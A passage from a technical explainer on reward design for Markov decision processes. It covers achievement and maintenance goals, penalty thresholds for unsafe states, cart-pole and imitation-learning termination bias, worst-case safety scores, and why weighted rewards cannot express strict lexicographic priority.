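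| Criterion | Slow policy | Fast policy | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step penalty, γ = 1 | −∞ | −∞ | none |
| Probability, with or without cost as tie-breaker | 0.90 | 0.89 | slow |
| Expected cost, quitting costs 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,101 | fast |
| Expected cost, quitting costs 1,000,000 | 101,000 | 110,001 | slow |
| E[γ^T], γ = 0.999 | 0.331 | 0.889 | fast |
| E[γ^T], γ = 0.999999 | 0.899 | 0.890 | slow |
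| GUBS, K = 1 | 0.90 | 1.70 | fast |
| GUBS, K = 90 | 81.0 | 80.9 | slow |

The agent switches from the fast policy to the slow one when the quitting cost D is 99,900, when γ is about 0.99999, or when K is about 80.5. If the slow policy took ten million steps instead of a thousand, an agent with D = 1,000,000 or γ = 0.999999 would switch to the fast policy, while one with K = 90 would stay with the slow one. Freire and Delgado prove that no single D or γ prioritises the probability of reaching the goal in every environment. No single K does either, but K limits how much of that probability the agent gives up in any environment.

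The drawback of GUBS is that the best action can depend on the cost the agent has already accumulated. The planner therefore has to include that cost in the state, and tracking a thousand possible costs means about a thousand times as many states.

In tests on a river of 5 by 100 squares, the three methods offered similar trade-offs between cost and probability of arrival when the current swept swimmers downstream on 40% or 60% of their moves. At 80%, GUBS gave a lower probability of arrival for the same average cost. Freire and Delgado attribute this to a risk-averse utility function. But that function, e^(−0.1 × cost), is convex, like γ^T, so an agent that maximises its average is risk-seeking with respect to cost. A flatter curve improved the result, whether the original function is called risk-averse or risk-seeking.

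### How large a penalty keeps the agent safe?

All these criteria treat falling into the trap the same as any other failure to reach the condition. A designer who wants the robot to avoid the fall for its own sake can add a separate penalty for it. The penalty has to be large enough that every optimal policy avoids the trap whenever possible.

In a deterministic environment, a small penalty may be enough. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) makes unsafe states absorbing and gives them a reward of −C at every step. Setting C = 1 gives the construction of Dean and colleagues. The paper finds a sufficient C by comparing the most an agent can collect after an unsafe action with the least it can collect by staying safe. Suppose ordinary rewards lie between −1 and 0, and an unsafe action leads to the stairwell within H steps. The unsafe action is then worth at most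 −C × γ^H/(1 − γ), and staying safe is worth at least −1/(1 − γ), so any C above 1/γ^H is enough. At γ = 0.99, this threshold is 1.01 for an immediate fall and 1.11 for a fall ten steps later. The gamble with a 0.1% risk needed a penalty of 47 per step because the robot incurs it in only one of a thousand attempts.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, study a penalty that the agent pays once, on failing, after which it receives nothing more. With a step penalty, failure can then be attractive because it ends the stream of −1s. A robot 50 steps from its dock faces a discounted cost of 39.5 at γ = 0.99, so it may do better by throwing itself down the stairs. Massiani and colleagues prove that a penalty above the following threshold always prevents this:

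p* = [R × (1 − γ^(F+1))/(1 − γ) + (r_unsafe − r_safe)/γ − V_min] / γ^F

Here F is the longest time the agent can delay an unavoidable failure, and R is the highest reward per step it can collect in the meantime. V_min is the lowest value, under the best safe policy, of any state from which the agent can stay safe forever. The middle term compares the highest immediate reward for an unsafe action with the lowest for a safe one. If the robot falls at once, F = 0, R = −1 and the middle term is 0. If no safe state is more than 50 steps from the dock, the threshold is −1 + 39.5 = 38.5.

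The division by γ^F matters when failure comes slowly. At γ = 0.9, a penalty 20 steps away is discounted to 12% of its size, so it has to be about eight times as large to have the same effect as an immediate one. Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend penalising the earliest sign that failure has become unavoidable.

When the penalty is above the threshold, every optimal policy is safe and is also the best of the safe policies for the original task. Raising the penalty further does not, in theory, change which policies are optimal, so the penalty acts as a prohibition. Very large penalties can still make it harder for a learner to explore in practice.

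The other rewards also affect how large the penalty must be. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, with γ = 0.6. When the only reward was 1 for reaching the right orbit at rest, any positive penalty was enough. When the satellite was rewarded for being near the right height at any speed, the penalty had to be at least 111. A reward that discouraged high speed and fuel use raised the minimum to 136.

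The proof assumes that actions have deterministic results, that an unavoidable failure happens within a bounded time, and that the designer tolerates no risk. The last assumption is essential. In one of their examples, the agent can either stay safe and earn nothing, or earn 1 and fail. The designer accepts a small risk, and the best policy within that limit chooses to fail 10% of the time. A penalty below 10 makes the agent always fail, and one above 10 makes it never fail. At exactly 10, the agent is indifferent between all mixtures of the two options, including certain failure, so no penalty makes the policy the designer wants the only optimal one.

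Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, allow for chance. They consider undiscounted tasks in which every unsafe state ends the run, and call a policy safe if it makes the probability of ending in one as small as possible. Their *minmax penalty* depends on two properties of the environment. The diameter is the longest expected time to the end of a run, over all starting states and all policies certain to end it. The controllability measures the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the chance of a safe ending. If R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards, a safe policy is optimal whenever the reward for an unsafe ending is below both R_min and

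(R_min − R_max) × diameter / controllability

For the choice between a safe 10-step route and a 5-step route with a 0.1% risk, the diameter is 10 and the controllability is 0.001. With rewards from −1 to 0, the bound is −10,000. Comparing the two routes directly shows that a penalty of about 5,000 is enough. The bound is sufficient, but this example contradicts Nangue Tasse and colleagues' claim that any milder penalty leaves the optimal policy unsafe. The definition of controllability also has to exclude pairs of equally safe policies, since any such pair would make the controllability zero.

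An agent that is still learning knows neither quantity, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues have it track its lowest and highest value estimates and use the difference as the penalty. They tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles, where any collision ended the run. A standard learning method and two methods that treat safety as a separate constraint earned more reward but still collided fairly often. The agent with the learned penalty collided far less and still learned to reach the goal. In a smaller grid world with lava, penalties that were too small gave unsafe policies, while very large ones slowed learning.

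Later work looks at disturbances as well as penalty size. Massiani et al. (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, combine penalties with a bonus for choosing varied actions. They show that an ordinary learning problem can approximate one with strict safety constraints as closely as desired, and in their experiments the resulting policies handled disturbances better. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, develop special value functions for tasks in which the agent must reach one threshold and always avoid another. They argue that methods which blend a goal and a constraint into one objective need intricate reward design and tuning.

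## Keeping a condition true

In asap-maint(p, q), the agent keeps q true only until it reaches p. Many tasks, such as keeping a greenhouse warm, have no end point to reach. Dean and colleagues give two goals for such tasks, both with the usual rewards of 0 where p holds and −1 elsewhere. For alap(p), the designer makes every state where p fails absorbing, so that, in their words, "no good results can ensue" after a failure. For amap(p), the designer leaves the environment unchanged.

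### One lapse or many

Suppose the greenhouse's heater is wearing out. If the controller keeps running it, the greenhouse stays warm for ten steps, and then the heater breaks for good. If the controller services it now, the greenhouse is too cold at the next step but warm from then on. With γ = 0.99, the two goals lead to different choices.

| Goal | Run the heater until it breaks | Service it now | Controller's choice |
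|---|---|---|---|
| alap(p) | −90.4 | −99 | run it |
| amap(p) | −90.4 | −0.99 | service it |

Running the heater gives a return of −0.99^10/0.01 ≈ −90.4 under both goals, because the warmth never comes back. Servicing it gives a single reward of −1 under amap(p), but under alap(p) the first cold step is absorbing, so the warmth never returns in the model and the −1 repeats forever.

alap(p) suits conditions that matter only until the first failure. If a freezer holds samples that a single thaw would ruin, there is nothing left to protect afterwards. For a greenhouse full of hardy plants, amap(p) is closer to what the owner wants.

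After the first lapse, an alap agent has no reason to repair anything. Every action in an absorbing state has the same value, here −100, even if pressing a reset button would restart the real heater. A designer who wants the greenhouse warm again has to give the controller a new goal, such as asap(p). An alap agent also has no reason to warm a greenhouse that starts cold, whereas an amap agent would begin by warming it.

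amap(p) has a weakness of its own, which is that it favours late lapses over early ones. At γ = 0.99, one cold step at the next moment costs 0.99, while two cold steps in a row, beginning 100 steps from now, cost only 0.73. The controller therefore puts off the service even if the delay doubles the time that the heater is out of action. Averaging the reward over an infinite future would remove this preference, but then any finite number of cold steps would cost nothing at all.

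Maintenance goals also call for a different envelope, the small set of states the planner considers first. For asap(p), Dean and colleagues want the initial envelope to include some path to the goal, since without one the policy is essentially random. For alap(p), the initial envelope can be just the current state, and a good envelope needs only a cycle or a set of states in which the agent can stay with high probability.

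### What an alap agent maximises

Let T now be the number of steps until p first fails. The agent collects 0 before step T and −1 at every step from T onwards, which adds up to −γ^T/(1 − γ). The value of a policy under alap(p) is therefore

V = −E[γ^T] / (1 − γ)

If p never fails, γ^T counts as 0 and the policy gets the highest possible value, 0.

This formula avoids a problem with "always p", which gives every policy the same score when all of them are certain to fail eventually. With γ = 0.99, a policy with a 1% risk of losing p at each step has a value of −49.7, and one with a 2% risk has a value of −66.4. The agent therefore prefers the first policy, even though both are certain to lose p eventually.

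An asap agent maximises E[γ^T], while an alap agent minimises it. The goal alap(p) is the reverse of asap(not p). At every step, one reward function gives −1 and the other gives 0, so for any policy the two values add up to −1/(1 − γ), and raising one lowers the other.

Maintenance goals also reverse the attitude to gambles that achievement goals produce. Suppose the controller can choose between two old heaters. One lasts exactly 10 steps, and the other lasts either 1 step or 21 steps with equal probability. At γ = 0.9, the first has a value of −3.49 and the second −5.05, so the controller chooses the first, even though the second lasts 11 steps on average. At γ = 0.99, the values are −90.4 and −90.0, so it chooses the second. A robot choosing between two routes to its dock with these same arrival times would take the uncertain route at γ = 0.9 and the certain one at γ = 0.99.

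An alap agent is therefore risk-averse about how long the condition holds, which is probably what most designers want from a maintenance goal. As with asap(p), though, γ sets how risk-averse the agent is, so a designer who chose γ only for convenience may get a controller that gives up a lot of average running time to avoid an early failure.

Setting γ to 1 solves the problem for asap(p) but not here. The −1 after a failure would repeat forever, undiscounted, so any policy with some chance of failing would score minus infinity. A designer who wants to maximise the average time until failure needs a different reward.

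### Balancing a pole

The standard test of such a goal is to balance a pole on a cart. The pole swings freely on a hinge, and the agent can only push the cart left or right. Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* describes the version in Gymnasium, a library of practice tasks for reinforcement learning. An *episode* (one run of the task) ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart leaves its stretch of track, or 500 steps have passed.

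By default, the agent receives +1 for every step, including the last. An optional setting gives −1 for the step on which the agent fails and 0 for all others. If a run fails on step K, its discounted total is (1 − γ^K)/(1 − γ) under the first reward and −γ^(K−1) under the second. Without the 500-step limit, both rewards rank policies by E[γ^K], with smaller values ranked higher, as alap(p) does. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, quoted in a post on AI Stack Exchange, uses the second reward with discounting to treat pole balancing as a task without end.

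Without discounting, the two rewards express different goals. Under the first, a run's total reward is the number of steps it lasts, up to 500. Under the second, the total is −1 if the run fails, no matter when, and 0 if it reaches the limit. A policy that always fails on step 499 therefore scores higher on average under the first reward (499 against 255) than one that lasts 500 steps half the time and fails on step 10 otherwise. It scores lower under the second (−1 against −0.5), which depends only on the chance of reaching the limit.

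The 500-step limit can mislead a learning agent. If the pole is still upright at step 500, the agent could go on to earn up to 100 more in discounted reward with γ = 0.99, but an agent that treats the limit as a fall learns to value that future reward at zero. Older versions of the library reported both kinds of ending with a single flag, "done". According to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, current versions report "terminated" and "truncated" separately. In the pole task, "terminated" marks a failure and "truncated" marks the time limit.

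### When failing pays

Ending an episode is equivalent to moving the agent to an absorbing state with a reward of 0. This does no harm in the default pole task, since balancing earns more than 0. But suppose a designer who wants to save energy replaces the +1 with a penalty of 0.1 per push. At γ = 0.99, balancing the pole forever then has a value of −10, while letting it fall after ten pushes has a value of −0.96. The best policy is therefore to drop the pole as fast as possible. A separate penalty for the fall would prevent this only if it were larger than 10.

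Adding a constant c to every reward can cause the same mistake. If the absorbing state goes on collecting rewards, the total of every run changes by c/(1 − γ), so the order of policies stays the same. If the episode ends after K steps instead, the total changes by c × (1 − γ^K)/(1 − γ), which depends on K. A positive constant then favours longer episodes, and a negative one favours shorter episodes.

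The table compares a pole that falls after ten steps with one that never falls, again with γ = 0.99 and no time limit.

| Reward per step while upright | Reward per step after the fall | Falls after 10 steps | Never falls | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9.6 | 100 | never falls |
| 0 | −1 | −90.4 | 0 | never falls |
| −1 | −2 | −190.4 | −100 | never falls |
| 0 | none, episode ends | 0 | 0 | indifferent |
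| −1 | none, episode ends | −9.6 | −100 | falls |

In the second and third rows, the reward in every state is 1 lower than in the row above, so both totals drop by 100 each time and the gap between them stays the same. In the last two rows, the reward for each upright step is 1 or 2 lower than in the first row, but there are no steps after the fall whose reward could be lowered too. Subtracting 1 removes any reason to balance the pole, and subtracting 2 gives the agent a reason to drop it.

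### The same bias in imitation learning

A designer may introduce this bias without writing a reward by hand. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports it in a family of methods that learn to imitate an expert from recorded demonstrations. These methods train a classifier, the *discriminator*, to estimate the probability D that a step came from the expert rather than the learner. The learner's reward increases with D.

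Because the methods implicitly give absorbing states a reward of 0, the sign of the other rewards affects whether the learner prolongs or ends an episode, whatever the expert was trying to do. One common reward formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so it encourages the learner to keep the episode going. Another, log D, is never positive, so it encourages the learner to end the episode.

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the first case with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and from there to the goal. A learner could instead go back from state 2 to state 1 once and then repeat the expert's route. In their calculation, the move from 1 to 2 earns about 0.3, the move to the goal earns 0.477, and the step back earns almost nothing because the expert never took it. At γ = 0.99, the detour therefore earns more discounted reward than the expert's route (1.06 versus 0.77).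 The expert's route would earn more only if the move from 1 to 2 earned less than about 2% of the reward for the move to the goal.

Their experiments show that the sign of the reward can account for much of an agent's behaviour. In one, they replaced the trained discriminator with one that output D = 0.5 at every step, so the reward was a positive constant and carried no information about the expert. The task was Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot earns a bonus for staying up. The agent reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the method has learned anything from the demonstrations.

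The same formula, −log(1 − D), did harm on tasks where speed matters. A simulated robot arm had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, in as few frames as possible. Without special treatment of absorbing states, the agent failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations. A third formula can give rewards of either sign, but most are negative early in training because the discriminator easily recognises the learner's clumsy steps. As a result, agents commonly learned to end the episode early.

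Kostrikov and colleagues address this by treating what happens after an episode ends as part of the task. They add an explicit absorbing state, marked by an extra variable, and let the discriminator learn a reward for it as it does for any other state. If the expert's episodes end in success, the absorbing state gets a good reward, which gives the learner an incentive to reach it. With this change, the agent learned the arm tasks quickly. Computing the infinite sum of the absorbing state's rewards directly is equivalent in theory but was much less stable in practice.

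### Maintenance on a simulated robot

Roboticists who study open-ended learning tested separate rewards for maintenance, approach, avoidance and achievement on a simulated e-puck, a small two-wheeled robot with proximity sensors, in a walled arena five metres square. The maintenance reward was 1 when the robot's speeds, heading and sensor readings were close enough to a target state, and −1 otherwise. Doubling the rewards 0 and −1 and adding 1 gives the same values. Each trial lasted 25,000 steps whatever the robot did, so adding the constant did not change the ranking of policies, and the reward ranks them as amap(p) does.

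The approach reward went to any step that brought the robot closer to the target state, and the avoidance reward to any step that took it further away. The achievement reward went to any step that produced a particular change, such as an increase in the speed of both wheels. The table gives some averages over ten trials.

| Type of goal | Target | Steps that earned the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | forward at high speed | 2.0% |
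| Maintenance | backward at high speed | 3.6% |
| Maintenance | stop for an obstacle in front | 0.01% |
| Approach | forward at high speed | 32% |
| Avoidance | forward at high speed | 37% |
| Achievement | speed up both wheels | 26% |
| Achievement | detect an obstacle in front | 0.2% |

The robot could hold "forward at high speed" only until it met a wall. It learned to turn round and build up speed again, and it held the condition for up to about 154 steps in a row. Under an alap reward, it would have had nothing left to do after the first wall.

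Stopping for an obstacle was much harder to learn, mainly because the robot rarely had the opportunity. It had to be next to a particular wall with the right heading and wheel speeds, and only about 0.002% of its possible situations met those conditions. Shrinking the arena to 25 centimetres square made such situations 400 times as likely, which gave the robot a better chance to learn.

The roboticists concluded that maintenance goals are easier to learn than achievement goals, and that approach and avoidance goals are easier still. But the figures for approach and avoidance are weak evidence of learning. The robot earned the approach reward on about a third of its steps for all twelve targets, including one that no position in the arena could produce. A robot that ignored the target would also move closer to it on some steps and away from it on others. The achievement results vary widely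 with the target. The robot earned the reward for "no change" on every step but never earned the reward for several other targets, because its speeds and headings were too coarse to register a small turn.

In a second set of trials, hand-written rules switched between the rewards depending on the situation. For wall following, the robot had to keep moving forward in open space and turn when it met an obstacle. With a simpler description of its state, the robot received the active reward on 67% of steps when following walls, 54% when avoiding obstacles and 59% when following a track.

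### Scoring a run by its worst moment

With rewards of 0 and −1, a pole leaning at 11.9 degrees earns the same reward as an upright one. In *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019) go further and call rewards that add up over time unsuitable for reasoning about safety. They score a run by its worst moment instead.

To do this, the designer supplies a margin g(s), which is positive where the condition holds and negative where it fails. For the pole, the margin could be 12 degrees minus the angle of lean. A run's score is the smallest margin at any point along it. In a world without chance, the best achievable score satisfies a one-step equation, which *CrossSafe* (2026) states in this form, with h for the margin:

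V(s) = min{g(s), max V(s′)}

The maximum is over the agent's actions, each of which leads to a next state s′. If V(s) is at least 0, the agent can keep the condition true for ever from s. This is the same goal as "always p", except that it also distinguishes between failing policies by how badly they fail.

The worst-moment score does not depend on how long a lapse lasts or when it happens. Suppose the broken heater would leave the greenhouse 2 degrees too cold forever, while servicing the heater would make it 3 degrees too cold for a single step. The score is higher if the heater is left to break (−2) than if it is serviced (−3), whereas an amap agent would service it.

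The equation is also hard to learn from, because it can have many solutions. If a robot stands still with a margin of 2, it becomes V = min{2, V}, which holds for 2 but also for 1 and for −50. Fisac and colleagues introduce a discount to solve this problem:

V(s) = (1 − γ) × g(s) + γ × min{g(s), max V(s′)}

Roughly, the run now ends at each step with probability 1 − γ, and its score is the smallest margin up to that point. The only solution for the motionless robot is now V = 2.

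If the margin takes only the values +1 and −1, the discounted score of a policy is 1 − 2E[γ^T], where T is again the time of the first failure. This score ranks policies exactly as alap(p) does, so worst-moment scoring can rank them differently only when the margin has more than two values. Because of the discount, a run that is certain to fail can still have a positive score, and an agent might then class its starting state as safe. This happens if the first failure comes at step 69 or later for γ = 0.99, or at step 693 or later for γ = 0.999. A positive score guarantees permanent safety only in the limit as γ approaches 1.

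Fisac and colleagues used this equation in Q-learning and checked the results against exact and numerical solutions of small problems. They then used the method to learn safe states and policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. Older methods of safety analysis are practical only for small problems.

Later work gives reason to doubt that sums are unsuitable. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a cost that adds up over time and proves that the resulting value identifies exactly the states from which a system can reach a given region within a time limit. Similarly, the optimal value of alap(p) is 0 in exactly those states from which some policy is certain never to lose p. A sum can therefore identify the safe states, but with rewards of 0 and −1 it does not measure how close the agent comes to the edge.

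In a noisy world, there may be no state from which an agent is certain to stay safe forever, so designers need to work with the probability of staying safe instead. *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for assessing the safety of robots whose movements are partly random.

Most robots have a task besides staying safe. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) combines the worst-moment equation with an ordinary task reward. Broadly, the combined equation values an action at the smaller of two numbers: the task reward the agent can expect from then on, and the safety score of its current policy. A policy that collects a lot of reward but comes close to failure is therefore valued no higher than its safety score. Because the policy depends on the combined value and the safety score depends on the policy,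 the agent updates the safety score quickly and the combined value slowly.

Rao and colleagues prove that, in finite worlds, learning converges to a policy that maximises the task reward while always staying safe, even against an opponent who sees each action before disturbing it. When they use neural networks instead of exact tables, they report almost no safety violations on simulated control tasks. But to use the equation, the designer has to compare unlike quantities, such as a margin in degrees and a task reward in points. Rao and colleagues scale the margin to match the task's returns, and that scale affects where the agent stops pursuing the task and starts protecting its margin.

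## Preferring one goal to another

Most robots have more than one goal. A designer may write a reward function for each, but an MDP has only one, so the designer has to combine them. Dean and colleagues give rules for joining two goals with "or" and with "and", which work as intended, and a formula for preferring one goal to another, which does not.

### Joining goals with "or" and "and"

Suppose a robot can charge at either of two docks, one 2 steps away and the other 50. The goal "asap(p) or asap(q)" is satisfied if the robot goes straight to either dock, even the one 50 steps away. The goal "asap(p or q)" requires it to reach any dock as soon as possible, so it must go to the near one. Dean and colleagues prefer this version. Its reward in each state is the larger of the rewards for asap(p) and asap(q), which is 0 where p or q holds and −1 elsewhere. The states with reward 0 are absorbing.

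For "asap(p and q)", the reward is the smaller of the rewards for p and q, so it is 0 only where both conditions hold. This works for "at the dock" and "carrying the coffee", but not for "in the kitchen" and "in the mail room". The robot can't be in both rooms at once, so the reward is −1 in every state and all policies have the same value.

The same rules apply to alap and amap goals. For a greenhouse that should be warm (p) and humid (q), amap(p and q) gives −1 whenever at least one condition fails. If the power supply can run the heater or the humidifier but not both, the controller gets −1 whether it runs one of them or neither. Adding the rewards for amap(p) and amap(q) instead would favour running one, since a warm, dry greenhouse would earn −1 and a cold, dry one −2.

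Dean and colleagues call "asap(p) and asap(q)" meaningless in general, because the two goals usually conflict. Suppose the kitchen is 3 steps west of a robot and the mail room is 5 steps east. If the robot goes to the kitchen first, it reaches the kitchen at step 3 and the mail room at step 11. If it goes to the mail room first, it reaches the mail room at step 5 and the kitchen at step 13. Neither policy reaches both rooms as soon as possible. The designer could minimise a weighted total of the two arrival times, but would have to choose the weights, because "asap(p) and asap(q)" doesn't specify them. The robot would go to the mail room first if the weight on its arrival time there were more than 5/3 of the weight for the kitchen.

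### Testing the formula for a preferred goal

Sometimes either condition will do, but the designer would rather have p than q, provided that p doesn't take much longer to reach. For this case, Dean and colleagues give the formula

r(s) = max(α × r_p(s), β × r_q(s))

where r_p and r_q are the usual rewards of 0 and −1, and α and β represent how desirable the two conditions are. The table works this out for α = 2 and β = 1. The last column adds 1 to both rewards before scaling them.

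| State | r_p | r_q | max(2r_p, r_q) | max(2(r_p + 1), r_q + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only p holds | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Only q holds | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both hold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Neither holds | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The printed formula gives 0 at both p and q, because 0 times any weight is 0. For any positive weights, it equals the plain reward for "p or q" multiplied by the smaller weight, so the robot goes to whichever condition is nearer, regardless of which one the designer prefers.

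The formula does work if r_p and r_q are 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, as in the last column. The constant added to get these values makes a difference because it is added before the scaling, unlike a constant added to a finished reward function. The repaired reward is α at p, β at q and 0 elsewhere, and both kinds of goal state are absorbing.

If the robot reaches p after m steps, it collects α at every step from then on, which is worth γ^m × α/(1 − γ). Reaching q after n steps is worth γ^n × β/(1 − γ). The robot therefore prefers p when

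m − n < ln(α/β) / ln(1/γ)

With α = 2β, the robot will go up to 68 steps further for p than for q at γ = 0.99, but only 6 steps further at γ = 0.9. For a given γ, this limit is the same whether q is 1 step away or 1,000.

The discount factor now affects both the strength of the preference and the robot's attitude to risk. If every policy worth considering is sure to reach p or q, the designer can separate these two effects by setting γ to 1. Each step then gives a reward of −1, and finishing at q adds a single penalty of c. The robot prefers p if reaching it takes, on average, fewer than c more steps than reaching q.

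With discounting, a stronger preference can require very unequal weights. For the robot to go 500 steps further for p, the ratio α/β must be about 152 at γ = 0.99 and about 8 × 10²² at γ = 0.9.

### Weights and strict priority

Some goals are so important that no gain on a lesser goal should make up for a loss on them. For a hospital robot, taking a blood sample to the laboratory (p) might matter this much more than taking the post to the office (q). *Lexicographic priority* ranks policies by the more important goal and uses the lesser one only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match. For example, policies can be ranked first by their probability of avoiding a dead end and then by their cost.

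Suppose policy A delivers the sample with probability 0.900 and never delivers the post, while policy B delivers the sample with probability 0.899 and always delivers the post. Strict priority ranks A first. To get the same result from a single undiscounted reward, the designer could assign a reward of w to the sample and 1 to the post. A then scores 0.900w and B scores 0.899w + 1, so A ranks first only if w is more than 1,000. If w is 100, B ranks first, by 90.9 to 90.

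In a finite MDP with known probabilities, a large enough weight on p always makes the right policy optimal. An agent with a single reward never needs to randomise, so the designer only has to consider policies that always take the same action in a given state, and there are finitely many. Let δ be the smallest non-zero amount by which any of them falls short of the best on p, and let D be the most by which any two of them differ on q. If the weight is above D/δ, a policy that falls short on p always loses more than it can gain on q. If A and B are the only options, δ is 0.001 and D is 1, which gives the threshold of 1,000.

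But the designer has to know δ. If a new corridor gives the robot a policy that delivers the sample with probability 0.8999 and always delivers the post, the weight must rise above 10,000. Skalse and Abate (2024) likewise note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that approximating strict priority with weights requires some prior knowledge of the highest values the agent can attain.

Even a weight that makes the right policy optimal does not rank all the other policies correctly. Suppose policy C makes a random draw at the start, then follows A with probability 0.999 and otherwise stays put. C delivers the sample with probability 0.8991, so strict priority ranks A first, then C, then B.

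| Policy | Delivers sample | Delivers post | Score, w = 100 | Score, w = 2,000 | Score, w = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9000 | 0 | 90.0 | 1,800.0 | 18,000 |
| C | 0.8991 | 0 | 89.9 | 1,798.2 | 17,982 |
| B | 0.8990 | 1 | 90.9 | 1,799.0 | 17,981 |

With a weight of 2,000 on the sample, A comes first, but B wrongly ranks above C. With a weight of 20,000, all three are in the right order. But if the robot stays put slightly more often, so that it delivers the sample with probability 0.89901, the policy should still rank above B, yet it scores only 17,980.2, which is less than B's score. For any weight w, some such policy has a probability of delivering the sample that is higher than B's by less than 1/w, and the weighted sum ranks the two wrongly. Giving the post no weight doesn't help, because the post still has to break ties between policies that do equally well on the sample.

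If the robot couldn't randomise, it would have finitely many policies, and a large enough weight would rank them all correctly. But many learning methods use randomised policies throughout training.

Strict priority also violates the continuity axiom in Bowling and colleagues' analysis of the reward hypothesis. The axiom requires that, for any three ranked options, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Suppose the options are delivering the sample, delivering the post and delivering neither. A gamble with any chance of delivering the sample is better than delivering the post for certain, and a gamble with no chance of it is worse, so no gamble is exactly as good as delivering the post. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) proposes an axiomatic framework for lexicographic MDPs of this kind.

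### Could a cleverer reward function do it?

A weighted sum is only one way to turn several rewards into one. Skalse and Abate prove that no other way would do better. They consider an MDP with k reward functions and any rule that ranks policies by their k values. The problem is *scalarizable* if a single Markov reward gives the same policy order in the same environment with the same discount factor. Their Theorem 1 states that if any reward function does this, then so does a weighted sum of the original ones:

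R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + w_kR_k(s, a)

The proof represents each policy by a list of numbers, one for each state-action pair. Each entry is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes that action in that state. The policy's value is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the corresponding reward, so it is a linear function of the list.

If a single reward reproduces the ranking, two policies with equal values on all k rewards must also have equal values on that single reward. The lists fill a continuous region because the agent can randomise. Skalse and Abate use this to extend the result from the lists of actual policies to the whole flat space that contains them. A linear function that depends only on the values of k other linear functions must be a weighted sum of them.

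Skalse and Abate compare this with John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem in social choice theory. The theorem assumes that if two options have the same expected utility for every member of a group, they have the same expected utility for the group. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In the comparison, the k reward functions correspond to the members' utilities.

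By their Corollary 2, no single Markov reward gives strict priority (the lexicographic order) if at least two of the reward functions are neither trivial, equivalent nor opposite. A trivial reward gives every policy the same value, equivalent rewards rank all policies the same way, and opposite rewards rank them in reverse.

The corollary has a short proof by contradiction. Suppose some reward R gives the lexicographic order. Then R never ranks a policy above one that does better on the top reward. By an earlier theorem, if two non-trivial rewards never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, they must rank all policies identically. But then R has a tie wherever the top reward has one, whereas the lexicographic order uses the lesser reward to break those ties.

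These results concern the ranking of all policies, so a large weight may still make the right policy optimal. Except in degenerate cases, they also apply to several other ways of combining goals. For example, no Markov reward can rank policies by how many rewards reach a given threshold, or by one reward subject to another reaching a threshold.

A Markov reward also cannot rank policies by the worst of their totals. This is consistent with the rule for "and", which takes the minimum of the rewards in each state, not of the totals. Suppose a greenhouse is warm only on even steps and humid only on odd ones. The state-by-state minimum is −1 at every step, as it would be if the greenhouse were always cold and dry. The worst total is only about half as bad, because each condition holds half the time.

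### Planning for the most valuable goal first

Priorities can also reduce the computation needed for planning. In *Prioritized Goal Decomposition of Markov Decision Processes*, Boutilier, Brafman and Geib (1997) divide the rewards into groups, solve a small MDP for each group and then merge the policies, giving priority to the groups with the most reward at stake.

The example is a workshop with two metal parts. The agent gets a reward of 10 if part 1 has a hole and is pressed, 7 if part 1 has paint on it, and 2 if part 2 has a hole. Drilling a pressed part heats the drill bit 90% of the time, and the agent can't drill with a hot bit. It can also drill by hand, which works 70% of the time. Drilling and pressing usually ruin the paint.

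The MDP for part 1 has 16 states and the MDP for part 2 has 8, while a single MDP for both parts would have 64. The difference grows quickly with the number of parts, because each further part multiplies the size of a combined MDP but adds only one more small MDP if the parts are solved separately.

The best policy for part 1 is to press it, drill it and then paint it. If the agent follows this policy when part 2 is already pressed, drilling either part will probably heat the bit and prevent it from drilling the other. The planner avoids this by working out which steps for part 1 depend on one another. Part 1 must be drilled and pressed before it is painted, but drilling and pressing can come in either order. The agent can therefore drill part 1 before pressing it, which leaves the bit cold, then drill part 2, and finally press and paint part 1.

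If drilling always heated the bit, the machine could drill only one of the parts. The planner would use the machine on part 1 and have the agent drill part 2 by hand.

Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that the merged policy may not be optimal. The planner first chooses a plan for the most valuable goals and then fits the lesser goals around it, even if a different plan would have left room for more of them. Several lesser goals can also be worth more together than one valuable goal. If finishing part 1 prevented the agent from finishing ten other parts worth 2 points each, the optimal policy would give up the 17 points for part 1 to get the other 20, but a planner that kept its first plan would still finish part 1.

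The method also assumes that the goals concern only the final state, that each action has one most likely result, and that the planner knows where the agent starts. If an action has an unlikely result, the agent can fall back on the policy for one of the groups. Boutilier and colleagues left for later work the question of how much reward the agent can lose through merging.

### Keeping the rewards separate

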